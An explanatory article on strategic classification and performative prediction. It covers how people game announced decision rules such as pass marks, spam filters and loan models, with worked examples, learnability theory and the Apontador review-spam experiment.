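# Strategic classification: how people respond to an announced evaluation rule, and how the evaluator can plan for it

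## The evaluator, the people judged and the announced rule

Strategic classification is a branch of machine learning that studies decisions about people who know how the decision is made and can change what it depends on. For example, a bank might announce what it considers when granting loans, or a university might announce its entry requirements. Applicants then change what they can about themselves, to the extent that it is worthwhile, and the bank or university judges them after those changes. Researchers use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, to work out how people will respond to a given rule and which rule works best once they have responded.

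The name comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which opens with an example about books. Children tend to do better at school the more books their parents own, so a selective school might count the books in an applicant's home. But books are cheap, and parents who learn of the count can buy many that nobody will read, so the school then learns very little from it.

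The school in this story is the evaluator, the party that announces a rule and acts on it. The applicant is the decision subject, a person or firm that the evaluator judges and that may respond to the rule. The number of books is a feature, an observable fact that the rule uses, and together the features are written x. The label, y, is whether the child will do well, which the school would like to know. A decision rule f turns features into a decision or a score. Papers often call the evaluator the learner or the principal, and the subject the agent; Hardt and colleagues call them Jury and Contestant.

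Evaluators usually get such a rule by collecting past cases with known features and labels, then using an algorithm to find the rule that makes the fewest errors on them. The method carries over to new cases if they come from the same population as the old ones. Here they do not, because parents who have seen the announcement buy books to raise their count, whereas past parents bought them to read. A bigger sample of past families would not help, because none of them was responding to this rule. Standard methods for populations that drift over time would not help either. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) pointed out that those methods let the data change, but not as a function of the classifier itself. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys the wider field that studies how using a predictive model shifts the population it predicts.

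The shift is also unusual in which people move. *Strategic ML* (Rosenfeld, 2024) explains that, in the simplest cases, only people in a band just short of the boundary between "reject" and "accept" do. They stop on the boundary, since going further would take more effort or money and gain them nothing. People already over the boundary or too far short of it stay where they are. If the evaluator moves the boundary, a different band of people moves.

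### The order of moves

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) sets out the fixed order of the game. Each subject first receives a randomly drawn set of features and a label. The evaluator then commits to a rule and announces it, without seeing the subject's features. The subject reads the rule and decides what to change, given their own features. The evaluator then sees only the changed features and applies the rule to them.

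What a change costs is the business of the cost function, c(x, x'), the price of going from features x to features x'. Many papers make it proportional to the distance between the two. Another common choice gives each set of features a price of its own and charges the difference, so that going from 50 books to 100 costs whatever the extra 50 books cost. The subject picks the change that leaves the most benefit after costs, the best response:

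Δ(x) = the x' that maximises f(x') − c(x, x')

Hardt and colleagues write acceptance as f = 1 and rejection as f = −1, so going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2. A rejected subject changes their features if they can reach an acceptable set at a cost of less than 2. At a cost of exactly 2 they would gain nothing, and the model assumes they stay put. The figure of 2 is only a choice of units, but the rest of the model depends on comparing the value of a better decision with the cost of getting it.

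The evaluator wants to classify as many people correctly as possible. Let h(x) be the true label of someone whose original features were x. The evaluator's payoff is the probability that h(x) = f(Δ(x)), meaning that the decision based on the person's altered features matches their true label. To find a good rule, the evaluator works out how everyone would respond to each candidate rule and counts the errors that would remain. A rule chosen to perform well after people have responded is a strategy-robust rule.

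Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds knowing that commitment. It is reasonable to assume this order where the law requires the evaluator to publish the rule. Hardt and colleagues add that secrecy is a weak defence anyway, since rules leak and outsiders can often reconstruct them from the decisions.

### One hundred applicants

Suppose 100 people apply to a college, one at each test score from 0 to 99. Those at 50 or above are qualified. Any applicant can raise their score by up to 10 points, say through coaching in test technique that leaves them no better prepared for the course. In terms of the cost function, each point might cost 1 unit of money and effort, with admission worth 10.5. Ten points are then worth buying and eleven are not. (Were admission worth exactly 10, the applicant at 40 would be indifferent about a mark of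 50 and would stay home.)

A pass mark of 50 produces no errors on last year's scores, which date from before anyone had a reason to respond. Once the college announces it, everyone with a score from 40 to 49 raises their score to exactly 50 and gets in. The college admits 60 people, 10 of whom are unqualified.

Now suppose the college announces a mark of 60. The applicant at 49 can reach only 59 and gives up, as does everyone below. The applicant at 50 can just reach 60, so the college admits exactly the 50 qualified people and makes no errors. But those who start between 50 and 59 must raise their scores to get in, even though they were already qualified. The lowest needs ten points, the next nine, and so on down to one, for a total of 55 points.

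| Pass mark | Who climbs | Admitted | Unqualified people admitted | Points qualified people must gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 to 49 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| 55 | 45 to 54 | 55 | 5 | 15 |
| 60 | 50 to 59 | 50 | 0 | 55 |

At each of these marks, ten people raise their scores, by a total of 55 points. Raising the mark shifts spending on coaching from unqualified people to qualified ones without reducing the total, and it improves the college's accuracy. An evaluator who considers only errors will therefore choose a mark of 60.

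The higher mark also works only because the college announces it. Suppose the college publishes 50 but quietly applies 60. Applicants between 40 and 49 raise their scores to 50 and fail, as the college intended, but qualified applicants between 50 and 59 see no reason to raise theirs, so they fail too. The college again makes ten errors, this time all rejections of qualified people.

### Gaming and improvement

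In the example, coaching is gaming because it changes the score without changing the label. If the applicants had instead gained the same ten points by learning the material, and had become qualified as a result, that would have been improvement, which is a change of features that also raises the label. In Podimata's examples from school admissions, a student who changes schools only to get a better class rank is gaming, and one who studies more is improving.

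Authors differ over whether gaming is dishonest. Hardt and colleagues use "gaming" for methods that break no rule but give an unintended advantage. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) describes dishonest actions, which people choose when they cost less than genuine effort. Defining gaming by whether the person's true label changes avoids this disagreement. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) made that definition precise by comparing the label a person had before with the label the same person would have had with the new features. The paper also concedes that the words "gaming" and "improvement" carry a moral judgement, usually the evaluator's.

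It can be hard to tell whether people who respond to a rule are improving or only gaming it. Miller and colleagues describe a software company that screens job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects, programs whose code anyone may read and help to write. Contributing may teach people to program, in which case an applicant who starts contributing to get the job improves. But skilled programmers may simply be more inclined to contribute, in which case the applicant is no more skilled than before. Skill and contributions would be correlated in the company's old records either way, so the correlation can't show which explanation is right. Intuition is not a reliable guide either. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality does not make them more productive, though it sounds as if it would.

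In the example with the mark of 50, once everyone has responded, nobody is left between 40 and 49 and eleven people score 50. One of them had that score before the announcement, and the other ten raised theirs to reach it. The number of people at each score changes in the same way whether the ten gamed or improved, but only gaming changes the share of people at 50 who are qualified. Everyone at that score was qualified before the announcement, and all eleven still are if the ten improved, but only one of the eleven is if they gamed.

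Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) proved a general version of this in *Causal Strategic Classification*. If none of the features a rule uses causes the label, people's responses to the rule can change both how common each combination of features is and how likely each label is given those features. If all of the features cause the label, and whatever else affects the label is independent of them, only how common each combination is changes. In the gaming case, collecting more data of the same kind does not help the evaluator tell apart the eleven at a score of 50, because they look exactly alike. But a college that knows the original population and the costs can work out in advance who will end up at 50, and set the mark at 60.

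That advice is bad if the applicants are really learning. With a mark of 50, the ten climbers become qualified and the college correctly admits 60 people. With a mark of 60, the same ten cannot reach the mark, so they do not try and stay unqualified, and the college correctly admits 50. Both marks are error-free, but the mark of 50 results in ten more qualified people. Miller and colleagues measure this improvement as the average label after people respond minus the average before, which is 0.10 for the mark of 50 and zero for the mark of 60. Read literally, their definition treats any rule that fails to raise the average as an incentive to game, and that includes the mark of 60.

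### Where the model came from

Economists worried about such responses long before computer scientists did. Writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is broader than what Goodhart wrote. It is also much vaguer than the game above, in which the number of people judged correctly falls by exactly ten and a different mark restores it.

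Robert Lucas explained the mechanism behind the problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Governments were using equations fitted to past data to simulate policies they had not yet tried. Lucas argued that those equations summarise what households and firms found it best to do under the old policy, so they change when a new policy changes what is best. A model can therefore forecast the next few quarters well and still be worthless for comparing policies, much as the mark of 50 made no errors on last year's scores. Lucas also argued that a government that wants to forecast how people will respond to a policy has to announce and explain it, because outsiders can hope to predict the response only if people understand the policy.

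Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, had by then worked out when a feature that people can change at will still carries information. Spence's employer can see applicants' schooling but not their productivity. In the paper's main example, one group of workers produces 1 and pays y for y units of schooling, while another produces 2 and pays only y/2. Schooling doesn't affect what anyone produces. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everybody else. The first group gets no schooling if 1 > 2 − y*, that is, if y* > 1. The second group gets y* units if 2 − y*/2 > 1, that is, if y* < 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, and raising it within that range only increases the productive group's costs, as the mark of 60 does for qualified applicants. The sorting depends on schooling costing the more productive group less. If it cost everyone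 the same, everyone would buy the same amount and the employer would learn nothing from it.

Something similar has happened to the cover letter. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that language models, by making writing almost effortless, have disrupted a signal employers had relied on. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the hiring platform Freelancer.com, which gave some of its workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Access to the tool made letters fit the job posts more closely, and the correlation between a well-fitted letter and a callback fell by 52%. Employers turned instead to work histories, which are harder to change quickly.

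In computer science, work on this problem began with spam. Dalvi and colleagues modelled a filter and a spammer as two players, each with its own gains and losses. The spammer looks for the changes that get a message through while losing the least, and makes them only if getting through is worth more than that loss. An email so disguised that it no longer sells anything is useless to its sender. The order of moves differs from that in the later model. The spammer first adapts to a filter built without considering spammers, and the filter's designer then adapts to the spammer. Also, only spammers respond to the filter, whereas in the college example the qualified may have to respond as well.

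In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) have the evaluator move first. They argue that planning for the worst an opponent could do is too pessimistic, because a spammer wants to make money and has no interest in harming the filter for its own sake. They also argue that treating the two sides as moving at the same time fails once the spammer can test messages against the filter before sending them. The follower, who moves second, is a single player who represents all senders of email, legitimate and abusive, and is penalized for every departure from the old data.

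Hardt and colleagues kept the order of moves but changed who is being judged. Their subjects are students and job applicants, many of whom deserve a favourable decision, so the same outcome can benefit both evaluator and subject. They also sought a rule that works on the whole population, whereas Brückner and Scheffer had defined their solution on the sample at hand. Most papers still start from Hardt and colleagues' version. For example, *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) defines perfectly rational subjects first, then makes them more realistic.

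The model is simple because it rests on many assumptions, which Rosenfeld lists. For example, it assumes that everyone faces the same costs and the evaluator knows them; that everyone knows the rule and responds to it perfectly; that responding never changes the label; that the game is played once; and that the evaluator cares only about accuracy. The result for the hundred applicants depends on several of these assumptions together. If half the applicants could raise their scores by 15 points and the other half by only 5, a mark of 60 would admit unqualified people from the first half and reject qualified people from the second, and no other single mark would sort everyone correctly.

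## Review spam in Brazil: the basic game for a yes-or-no decision

Apontador is a Brazilian social network where people recommend and review places. Some reviews are spam, and a spammer who learns how the site filters reviews can rewrite the next one to get through. Hardt and colleagues tested their model of strategic classification on 7,076 Apontador reviews, half of them spam. Spam filtering suits the basic version of the game because a filter either accepts or rejects each review.

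### The best that any rule can do

Here the true label h(x) is 1 if the review is genuine and −1 if it is spam. As before, the rule f gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so someone whose review is rejected changes it only if that costs less than 2.

Hardt and colleagues call the highest payoff that any rule can bring the evaluator the strategic maximum:

OPT = max over all rules f of Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))]

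where Δ(x) is the author's best response to f. For the college in the previous section the strategic maximum was 1, because a pass mark of 60 sorted everyone correctly. It can be much lower. Suppose spam differed from genuine reviews only in its length, and authors could change the length for nothing. Every author could then match any review that the filter accepts, so the filter would let through either everything or nothing. With equal amounts of spam and genuine reviews, the strategic maximum would be 0.5.

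To compute the strategic maximum directly, an evaluator would need to know the true label of every possible review and how common each one is, which evaluators usually don't. In the more realistic version of the game, the evaluator knows the cost function but otherwise has only a sample of old reviews with their labels. A learning algorithm is strategy-robust if, with high probability over the draw of the sample, its rule comes within a small error ε of the strategic maximum. The algorithm is therefore compared with the best anyone could do against review authors who respond to the rule, rather than with perfect accuracy.

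### Separable costs need only a threshold

Hardt and colleagues found a fast algorithm for costs of one particular form, which they call separable:

c(x, x') = max{0, c₂(x') − c₁(x)}

The cost of changing a review has one part that depends only on the final version and another that depends only on the original. In the simplest case, both parts use the same function g, which gives each review x a value g(x). For a spammer, g(x) could be the revenue lost by posting x instead of the most lucrative spam. Removing a link to malware raises g because the message no longer serves its purpose, while putting the link back costs nothing.

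With such costs, who gets through depends only on the lowest c₂ among the reviews the rule accepts. Call this value s. An author starting at x gets through if the rule accepts some x' with c₂(x') − c₁(x) < 2. The easiest accepted review to reach has c₂ = s, so the author gets through exactly when c₁(x) > s − 2. Two rules with the same s therefore let through the same authors. The evaluator can replace any rule with "accept everything whose c₂ is at least s" and only has to choose s.

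The algorithm chooses the threshold from the labelled examples. For each old review xᵢ, it computes c₁(xᵢ) and sets a candidate threshold sᵢ equal to the highest available value of c₂ between c₁(xᵢ) and c₁(xᵢ) + 2. It then counts how many old reviews the evaluator would get wrong by accepting those with c₁ of at least sᵢ − 2, the ones whose authors could reach the threshold. It also tries rejecting everything, and then publishes the candidate with the fewest mistakes. It doesn't need to try thresholds in between, because the count changes only when the threshold passes an example.

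If g can take any value, this amounts to finding the best cutoff on the old reviews and adding 2. Suppose there are six old reviews, with these prices:

| g(x) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | spam | genuine | spam | spam | genuine | genuine |
| Mistakes if this is the lowest review accepted | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The best cutoff is 3.0, with one mistake, which gives a published threshold of 5.0. The proof assumes that no change costs exactly 2, but moving from 3.0 to 5.0 does, so the evaluator should publish 4.9 instead. The authors at 3.0 and 3.7 then change their reviews and pass. The spammer at 2.2 would have to give up 2.7 to gain 2, so does not change the review. As with the college's higher mark, the genuine authors have to respond to the rule too. Their cost in the model is the revenue that a spammer would lose, which is hard to make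 sense of for somebody who only wants to recommend a restaurant.

### Why hard concepts become easy

Some patterns are hard to learn because nobody knows a fast way to extract them from examples, even when the examples contain enough information to identify them. The algorithm above is fast even if h is such a pattern, because it never searches for h. If two authors have the same c₁, exactly the same changes are worth making for both, so every rule treats them alike. If one is a spammer and the other is not, even an evaluator who knew h perfectly would misclassify one of them.

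So the result does not let evaluators avoid hard learning problems. If genuine reviews differ from spam by an intricate pattern in the wording, and spammers can reword their reviews without effort, the pattern is useless to the evaluator even if someone finds it. The algorithm may therefore classify poorly even though it comes close to the strategic maximum.

The guarantee also needs a lot of data if its constants are taken literally. The paper's formula requires about 400,000 examples to be within 0.1 of the strategic maximum with 95% confidence, though that figure covers the worst case and the constants are loose. A stronger version of the theorem lets the evaluator reuse one sample for many different labels, as when a school uses the same records to predict academic success and later to recruit basketball players. The stronger version requires the possible labellings to come from a family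 simple enough that a moderate sample can identify them, but finding them may still be computationally hard.

### The Apontador experiment

The Apontador data had 60 features, of which Hardt and colleagues kept the 15 that best told spam from genuine reviews. They rescaled each to have a standard deviation of 1 and gave each a cost coefficient by judgement:

| Change to the review or account | Cost per standard deviation | Features |
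|---|---|---|
| Reduce | 1 | Number of reviews of the place, place rating, emails, contact details, web links, phone numbers, numeric characters |
| Increase | 1 | Two sentiment scores, number of followers, ratio of followers to accounts followed |
| Increase | 0.1 | Words, distinct words, capital letters, number of reviews by the user |

The coefficients mostly stand for lost revenue. For instance, a spammer who posts on the pages of badly rated places reaches fewer people. Writing a longer review costs the spammer very little. The total cost is the sum of all these changes, or zero if the sum is negative. Because the cutoff applies only to the sum, a spammer can swap web links for an equivalent number of phone numbers at no cost, which seems reasonable. However, it seems unreasonable that a spammer can also gain followers at no cost by adding enough links at the same time.

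With this cost function, the evaluator scores each review by the same coefficients that measure the cost of changing it, and uses the labels only to set the threshold. Such a rule can do well only if spam and genuine reviews already score differently, and it might do badly if the coefficients are wrong. The authors called their values "rather arbitrary", so they tested what would happen if the costs were wrong.

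They did this in two ways. First, the simulated authors paid a cost that was not separable:

c_true(x, x') = (1 − ε) · max{0, α·(x' − x)} + ε · ‖x − x'‖²

Here α is the list of coefficients, and the last term is the squared straight-line distance, which penalizes every change. Second, the researchers gave the algorithm a different list, α', made by adding random noise to α. In one set of tests, the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors, was about 23 degrees. The researchers also varied how far review writers were willing to move, with "one unit of gaming" meaning a willingness to move one standard deviation in the direction of α.

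For comparison, they used a linear support vector machine, a standard method that separates two classes with a flat boundary and the widest possible margin. Earlier work had found this kind of method accurate on the Apontador data, but the method does not account for gaming. The strategy-robust rule beat it even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs were substantially wrong.

The authors then combined the two methods by replacing the assumed coefficients α' with the mixture (1 − γ)α' + γβ, where β is the list of weights that the support vector machine had learned. They tried values of γ from 0 to 1, and many of these hybrids were more accurate over a good range of conditions. At γ = 1 the rule differs from the support vector machine only in its threshold, which allows for gaming. Probably the most practical lesson of the experiment is that an evaluator can keep an existing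 rule and move its threshold. But no spammers took part, and the responses came from the same kind of formula that the algorithm plans for, with errors that the authors chose. The experiment therefore shows robustness to those errors but is little evidence of how spammers on Apontador would behave.

### What goes wrong with general costs

Many natural costs are not separable. Straight-line distance, for example, cannot be written as the difference between a value for the end point and a value for the starting point. Hardt and colleagues extended their algorithm to costs that are the minimum of k separable functions, as when an author can choose the least costly of k ways to change a review. The evaluator then has to set k thresholds together, and the running time grows like mᵏ for m examples. With 1,000 examples and three functions, there are a billion combinations. Any cost function on a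 finite population has this form, but k may be as large as the square of the population.

They also proved that no fast method can find the strategic maximum for costs in general unless P = NP, which is still an open question. The proof shows that an evaluator with such a method could also solve 3SAT quickly. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or not-b or c", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. No fast method for 3SAT is known, and finding one would give a fast method for every problem in the class NP.

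The proof turns a list of m clauses into a population. Every change costs either 1.5, which is worth paying, or 2.5, which is not. K stands for some large number, and the population contains:

- for each pair of clauses, a "pair group" of 2K qualified people;
- for each of the three alternatives in each clause, an "alternative group" of K(m − 1 − 1/m) unqualified people;
- for each two alternatives from different clauses that do not contradict each other, one unqualified person, the "link" between them;
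- one enormous group of unqualified people.

The enormous group can easily imitate any pair group, so the evaluator cannot accept the pair groups' own features. Accepting any link between a pair group's two clauses lets in that group's members, because they can imitate the link. But it also lets in the alternative groups at either end of the link, which can imitate it too.

With three clauses, the three pair groups have a total of 6K qualified people, and each alternative group has 5K/3 unqualified people. If the evaluator can pick one alternative from each clause so that none contradicts another, accepting the three links between them admits all 6K qualified people and only three alternative groups, or 5K unqualified people. That beats rejecting everyone by K, minus the three people at the links. If no such choice exists, links that serve all three pairs touch at least four alternative groups,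 with 20K/3 people, and the evaluator does better to reject everyone. The same arithmetic works for any larger number of clauses. So the strategic maximum exceeds the payoff from rejecting everyone exactly when some assignment satisfies all the clauses.

The problem in this construction is hard even though the evaluator knows everybody's label, the cost of a change is the same in both directions, and making the change in several steps never lowers the total. The theorem concerns the worst case and an error that shrinks as the population grows, so it does not rule out a fast algorithm that always comes within, say, one percentage point of the strategic maximum.

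### How many examples are enough

Besides computing time, an evaluator needs to know how large a sample must be. For a yes-or-no decision, the exact costs matter only because they determine which changes are worth making. The evaluator can therefore replace the cost function with a manipulation graph, which lists, for each feature profile, the others people can turn it into.

Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, give an example in which the usual method of training fails however much data there is. Half the population has profile A and is unqualified, and the other half has profile B and is qualified. People at A can imitate B, and people at B can imitate a third profile, C, that nobody starts with. The usual method picks a rule that fits the old data, so it accepts B and rejects A. Everyone at A then moves to B, and half of all decisions are wrong. Accepting only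 C would make no errors, because people at B can reach it and people at A cannot. The remedy is to judge each rule by the mistakes it would make on the sample after everyone in it had responded.

The sample size needed depends on how flexible the rules are. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A class of rules shatters a group of people if, for every way of dividing the group into accepted and rejected, some rule in the class produces that division. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group that the class shatters. Cutoffs on a single score have dimension 1, since no cutoff accepts the lower-scoring of two people and rejects the higher-scoring one. With dimension d, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to (d + log(1/δ))/ε², where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. If the dimension is infinite, no number of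 examples is enough for every population.

Zhang and Conitzer showed that the relevant dimension in the strategic setting is that of the effective rules. The effective version of a rule accepts everyone who will get in after responding. Moving to effective rules can make learning much easier. Suppose a bank offers a product to customers based on their savings, and customers can hide savings but not invent them. Whatever set of balances the bank accepts, everyone with at least the lowest accepted balance can get in, so every rule becomes a cutoff and the dimension falls from infinity to 1. But the dimension can also rise. The rules that each accept exactly one profile have dimension 1, but if the manipulation graph gives every subset of some group a profile that all its members can reach and the rest of the group cannot, the effective rules shatter the whole group.

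Hiding savings in several small steps achieves nothing that one large step could not. Such moves are transitive, meaning that if A can imitate B and B can imitate C, then A can imitate C. Zhang and Conitzer proved that when moves are transitive, the evaluator loses nothing by considering only rules that give nobody a reason to move. The required sample size then depends on the largest group in which nobody can imitate anybody else, and the evaluator needs no prior idea of what the right rule looks like. The college applicants' moves are not transitive, because an applicant at 40 can reach 50 and one at 50 can reach 60, but the one at 40 cannot reach 60. The best rule in that example works by making some applicants move.

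Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, allowed for people who want different outcomes. Some may want to be rejected. For example, some workers without paid leave preferred not to be tested for COVID-19 early in the pandemic because they feared losing income. Under separable costs, the effective dimension is still at most 2, whatever rules the evaluator considers. For linear rules, which accept people whose weighted sum of features is high enough, the effective dimension is at most one more than the number of features if a given change costs everyone the same amount. This is no higher than without gaming. But if the cost can vary from person to person, the effective dimension of linear rules can be infinite even with two features.

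### Finite menus and continuous moves

These results left open whether gaming could make a learnable class of rules unlearnable when the costs are simple. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) shows that it cannot if each person has at most k profiles to move to. If the original rules have dimension d, the effective rules have dimension at most about d·log(kd).

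The proof counts the ways a class of rules can treat people's possible profiles. A group of n people has at most n(k + 1) profiles among them, including those they could change to, and whether each person gets in depends only on how a rule treats these profiles. A class of dimension d can treat them in at most about (nk)ᵈ different ways, but shattering the n people requires 2ⁿ. Since 2ⁿ soon outgrows (nk)ᵈ, n cannot be much larger than d·log(kd). Cohen and colleagues also built examples in which the dimension is d·log k, so some dependence on k is unavoidable.

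They also point out that the evaluator does not need to have seen people's original features in advance. It can collect a sample by accepting everyone for a while, since nobody then has a reason to change anything, if it can tolerate the bad decisions in the meantime. If the evaluator does not know the manipulation graph but has a finite list of candidate graphs, it can still learn, though the sample it needs also grows with the logarithm of the length of the list.

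Most models, though, let people move anywhere within some distance, so each person can reach infinitely many profiles. In this setting a learnable class can become unlearnable, even if the cost is a norm, meaning an ordinary measure of distance. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025) had conjectured otherwise in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, after looking for such a class and not finding one. Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) disproved the conjecture in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* by constructing a class of rules on a single feature that has dimension 1 without gaming and infinite dimension once everyone can move by a fixed distance.

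The idea fits in a small example. Two people have scores of 1⅓ and 2⅓, and each can move by up to ⅓. Consider four rules:

| Scores the rule accepts | Person at 1⅓ | Person at 2⅓ |
|---|---|---|
| None | out | out |
| 1.1 only | in | out |
| 2.01 only | out | in |
| 1.11 and 2.11 | in | in |

No score is acceptable under two different rules, so without gaming the class cannot shatter even two people. With gaming it does, because the first person can reach both 1.1 and 1.11, and the decimals that separated the rules no longer matter. The same construction works for n people with 2ⁿ rules. Filmus and colleagues placed such families side by side, for every n and every distance, to obtain a single class that fails for all distances.

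This is consistent with the 2024 theorem. In the version with n people, each person can reach an acceptable score under half of the rules, and these scores are all different, so 2ⁿ⁻¹ destinations matter. The logarithm of that number is about n, so the theorem allows the dimension to reach n. As n grows, so does k, and the upper bound grows without limit. Cohen and colleagues assumed a menu of limited length, while Filmus and colleagues let people choose from a continuous range.

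The counterexample is contrived, and no lender or university would use rules like these. Filmus and colleagues show that learnability survives if one can write both the rules and the possible moves in a single formula that has a fixed number of adjustable parameters and uses only arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. This covers linear and polynomial rules, decision trees of limited depth and neural networks of a fixed design, together with the usual measures of distance. On a single feature, any such rule accepts a finite number of points and intervals, and it cannot encode an endless sequence in the decimals. If the formulas may also use the fractional part of a number, one short formula is enough to make the dimension infinite again.

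This settles whether enough data exists in principle, but gives only a rough idea of how much is needed. The sample size in the most general version of the theorem contains a constant that nobody knows how to compute. If the formulas contain only polynomials and no "there exists" or "for all", the dimension is at most of the order of p²·q·log D, where p is the number of parameters, q the number of features and D a measure of the formulas' length and degree.

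### Rules with curved boundaries

If a class of rules is learnable, the evaluator can find nearly the best rule in it, but gaming can still make that best rule less accurate. This doesn't happen with linear rules when the cost is straight-line distance. If people will move up to a distance α, everyone within α of the boundary gets in, which shifts the effective boundary by α. The evaluator can shift it back by raising the threshold, so gaming doesn't reduce accuracy.

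A curved boundary changes shape as well as position. Suppose a rule with two features accepts everyone inside a circle of radius r. After people respond, the effective rule accepts a circle of radius r + α. Even if the evaluator shrinks the original circle to a single point, the effective circle still has radius α, so it can never be smaller than that. In Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld's general formula, a boundary that curves around the accepted region with curvature κ (one over the radius of the best-fitting circle) becomes an effective boundary with curvature κ/(1 + ακ), which is always less than 1/α. Sharp corners around the accepted region become rounded. Small pockets of rejection disappear because everyone in them can reach the accepted region.

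Some decision boundaries are therefore impossible under gaming, whatever rule the evaluator announces. Neural networks are popular partly because a large enough one can approximate practically any boundary, but their effective versions cannot. The loss of accuracy can be severe. Suppose that applicants have a single score and come in well-separated groups of three, each with a qualified applicant in the middle and an unqualified one just to either side. To admit the qualified applicant, the evaluator has to accept some score within α of theirs, and at least one neighbour can reach that score too. Each correct admission therefore brings at least one wrong one, so no rule beats rejecting everybody, which is correct for two-thirds of applicants. Without gaming, a flexible enough rule would make no errors.

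Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld measured both effects on synthetic data. In the first experiment, they drew random polynomial rules of degree 1 to 10 and looked for the lowest degree that could describe each effective boundary. When people could move only a little, the degree hardly changed. With larger moves it rose, because parts of the boundary ran into each other and formed sharp points. With very large moves it fell again for the more complicated rules, because much of their boundary had vanished. In the second experiment, they computed the highest accuracy any rule could reach on two overlapping classes. Without gaming, a rule free to take any shape would have scored 100%. With gaming, the best possible accuracy fell as the classes overlapped more and as people could move further, but it stayed well above that of linear rules when the overlap was large. So curved rules can still be worth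 using, though an evaluator should not expect them to be as accurate as they were on old data.

### Finding the rule in practice

Even among linear rules, finding the one that makes the fewest errors after everyone responds can be computationally hard. Sundaram and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard if people can have any preferences, even when a given change is equally difficult for everyone. A fast method exists if every unqualified person wants to be accepted more than any qualified person does, which is plausible for spam but less so for college admissions.

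In practice, people who train models usually settle for a good rule instead of the best one. They start with some rule and adjust its parameters in small steps that reduce the error. To find these steps, they need the error to change smoothly with the parameters, but best responses can change abruptly. Someone who faces a cost of 1.99 moves all the way to the boundary, while someone who faces a cost of 2.01 does not move. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, therefore train with a smoothed version of the response, so that a small change in the rule produces a small change in the modeled response, which the training method can take into account.

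Even computing people's response is difficult when the boundary is curved. With a linear rule and straight-line distance, people move straight towards the boundary, and a simple formula gives their final position. With a curved boundary, they move in different directions, and there is generally no such formula. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) proposes computing the response with Lagrangian duality, a standard technique for optimization under constraints, used here to find the smallest change that gets a person accepted. In a test with a linear rule on synthetic data, where the right answer is known, this method reproduced the true best response exactly, while a simpler gradient-based method did not.

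## A lender that keeps retraining: how the population shifts with the rule

The methods described so far require the evaluator to know how hard each change is for people, or at least which changes they can make. Many evaluators know neither, so they retrain instead. A bank fits a model to past borrowers and uses it for a year. By then applicants have adapted to it, so the bank fits a new model to the new data, and applicants adapt again. This cycle may never end, and if it does, the bank may not end up with a good rule.

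Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied both questions in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Gaming is only one way this can happen. A bank that thinks a customer is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* gives the example of a navigation app that announces the fastest route, which then becomes congested because so many drivers take it.

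### A population for every rule

As Podimata explains, performative prediction makes assumptions about how smoothly the population changes, instead of modeling what each person wants and decides. Let θ stand for the numbers that define a rule, such as the weights a bank gives to income and debt, and let D(θ) be the population the bank faces when it uses θ, including people's features and labels. In strategic classification, D(θ) is the population after everyone has made their best response to θ. The same rule produces the same population, whatever rules came before it.

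Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, a measure of how far wrong rule θ is about a person z. The performative risk of a rule is its average loss on the population it produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over people z drawn from D(θ)

A rule is performatively optimal if no other rule has a lower performative risk. In strategic classification, this is the best strategy-robust rule. A rule θ is performatively stable if no other rule has a lower average loss on D(θ), the population that θ produced. A bank that retrains a stable rule gets the same rule back. The bank can check that a rule is stable by comparing rules on the data it already has, but to check that a rule is optimal, it has to know what data every other rule would have produced.

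Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but a loan works just as well. Suppose there are two kinds of borrower, x = 1 and x = −1. The bank predicts a default probability of ½ + θx and sets interest rates accordingly. The true probability is ½ + μx + εθx, where εθx is the effect of the bank's prediction. Let μ = ε = 0.2, and let the loss be squared error.

If the bank treats everyone alike, 70% of the x = 1 borrowers default. The bank learns this and predicts 70%, but the higher interest rate raises the default rate to 74%. It retrains and predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. The process settles at θ = 0.25, where the bank predicts 75% and 75% default. This rule is stable, with an average loss of 0.1875. The optimal rule, θ = ⅓, has a lower loss of about 0.183, even though it predicts that 83% of these borrowers will default when only 77% do. Exaggerating the difference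 between the two kinds of borrower pushes their default rates further apart, which makes their outcomes easier to predict. The rule is optimal only in the sense that it minimizes the bank's loss, which it does partly by causing defaults.

### Retraining the pass mark

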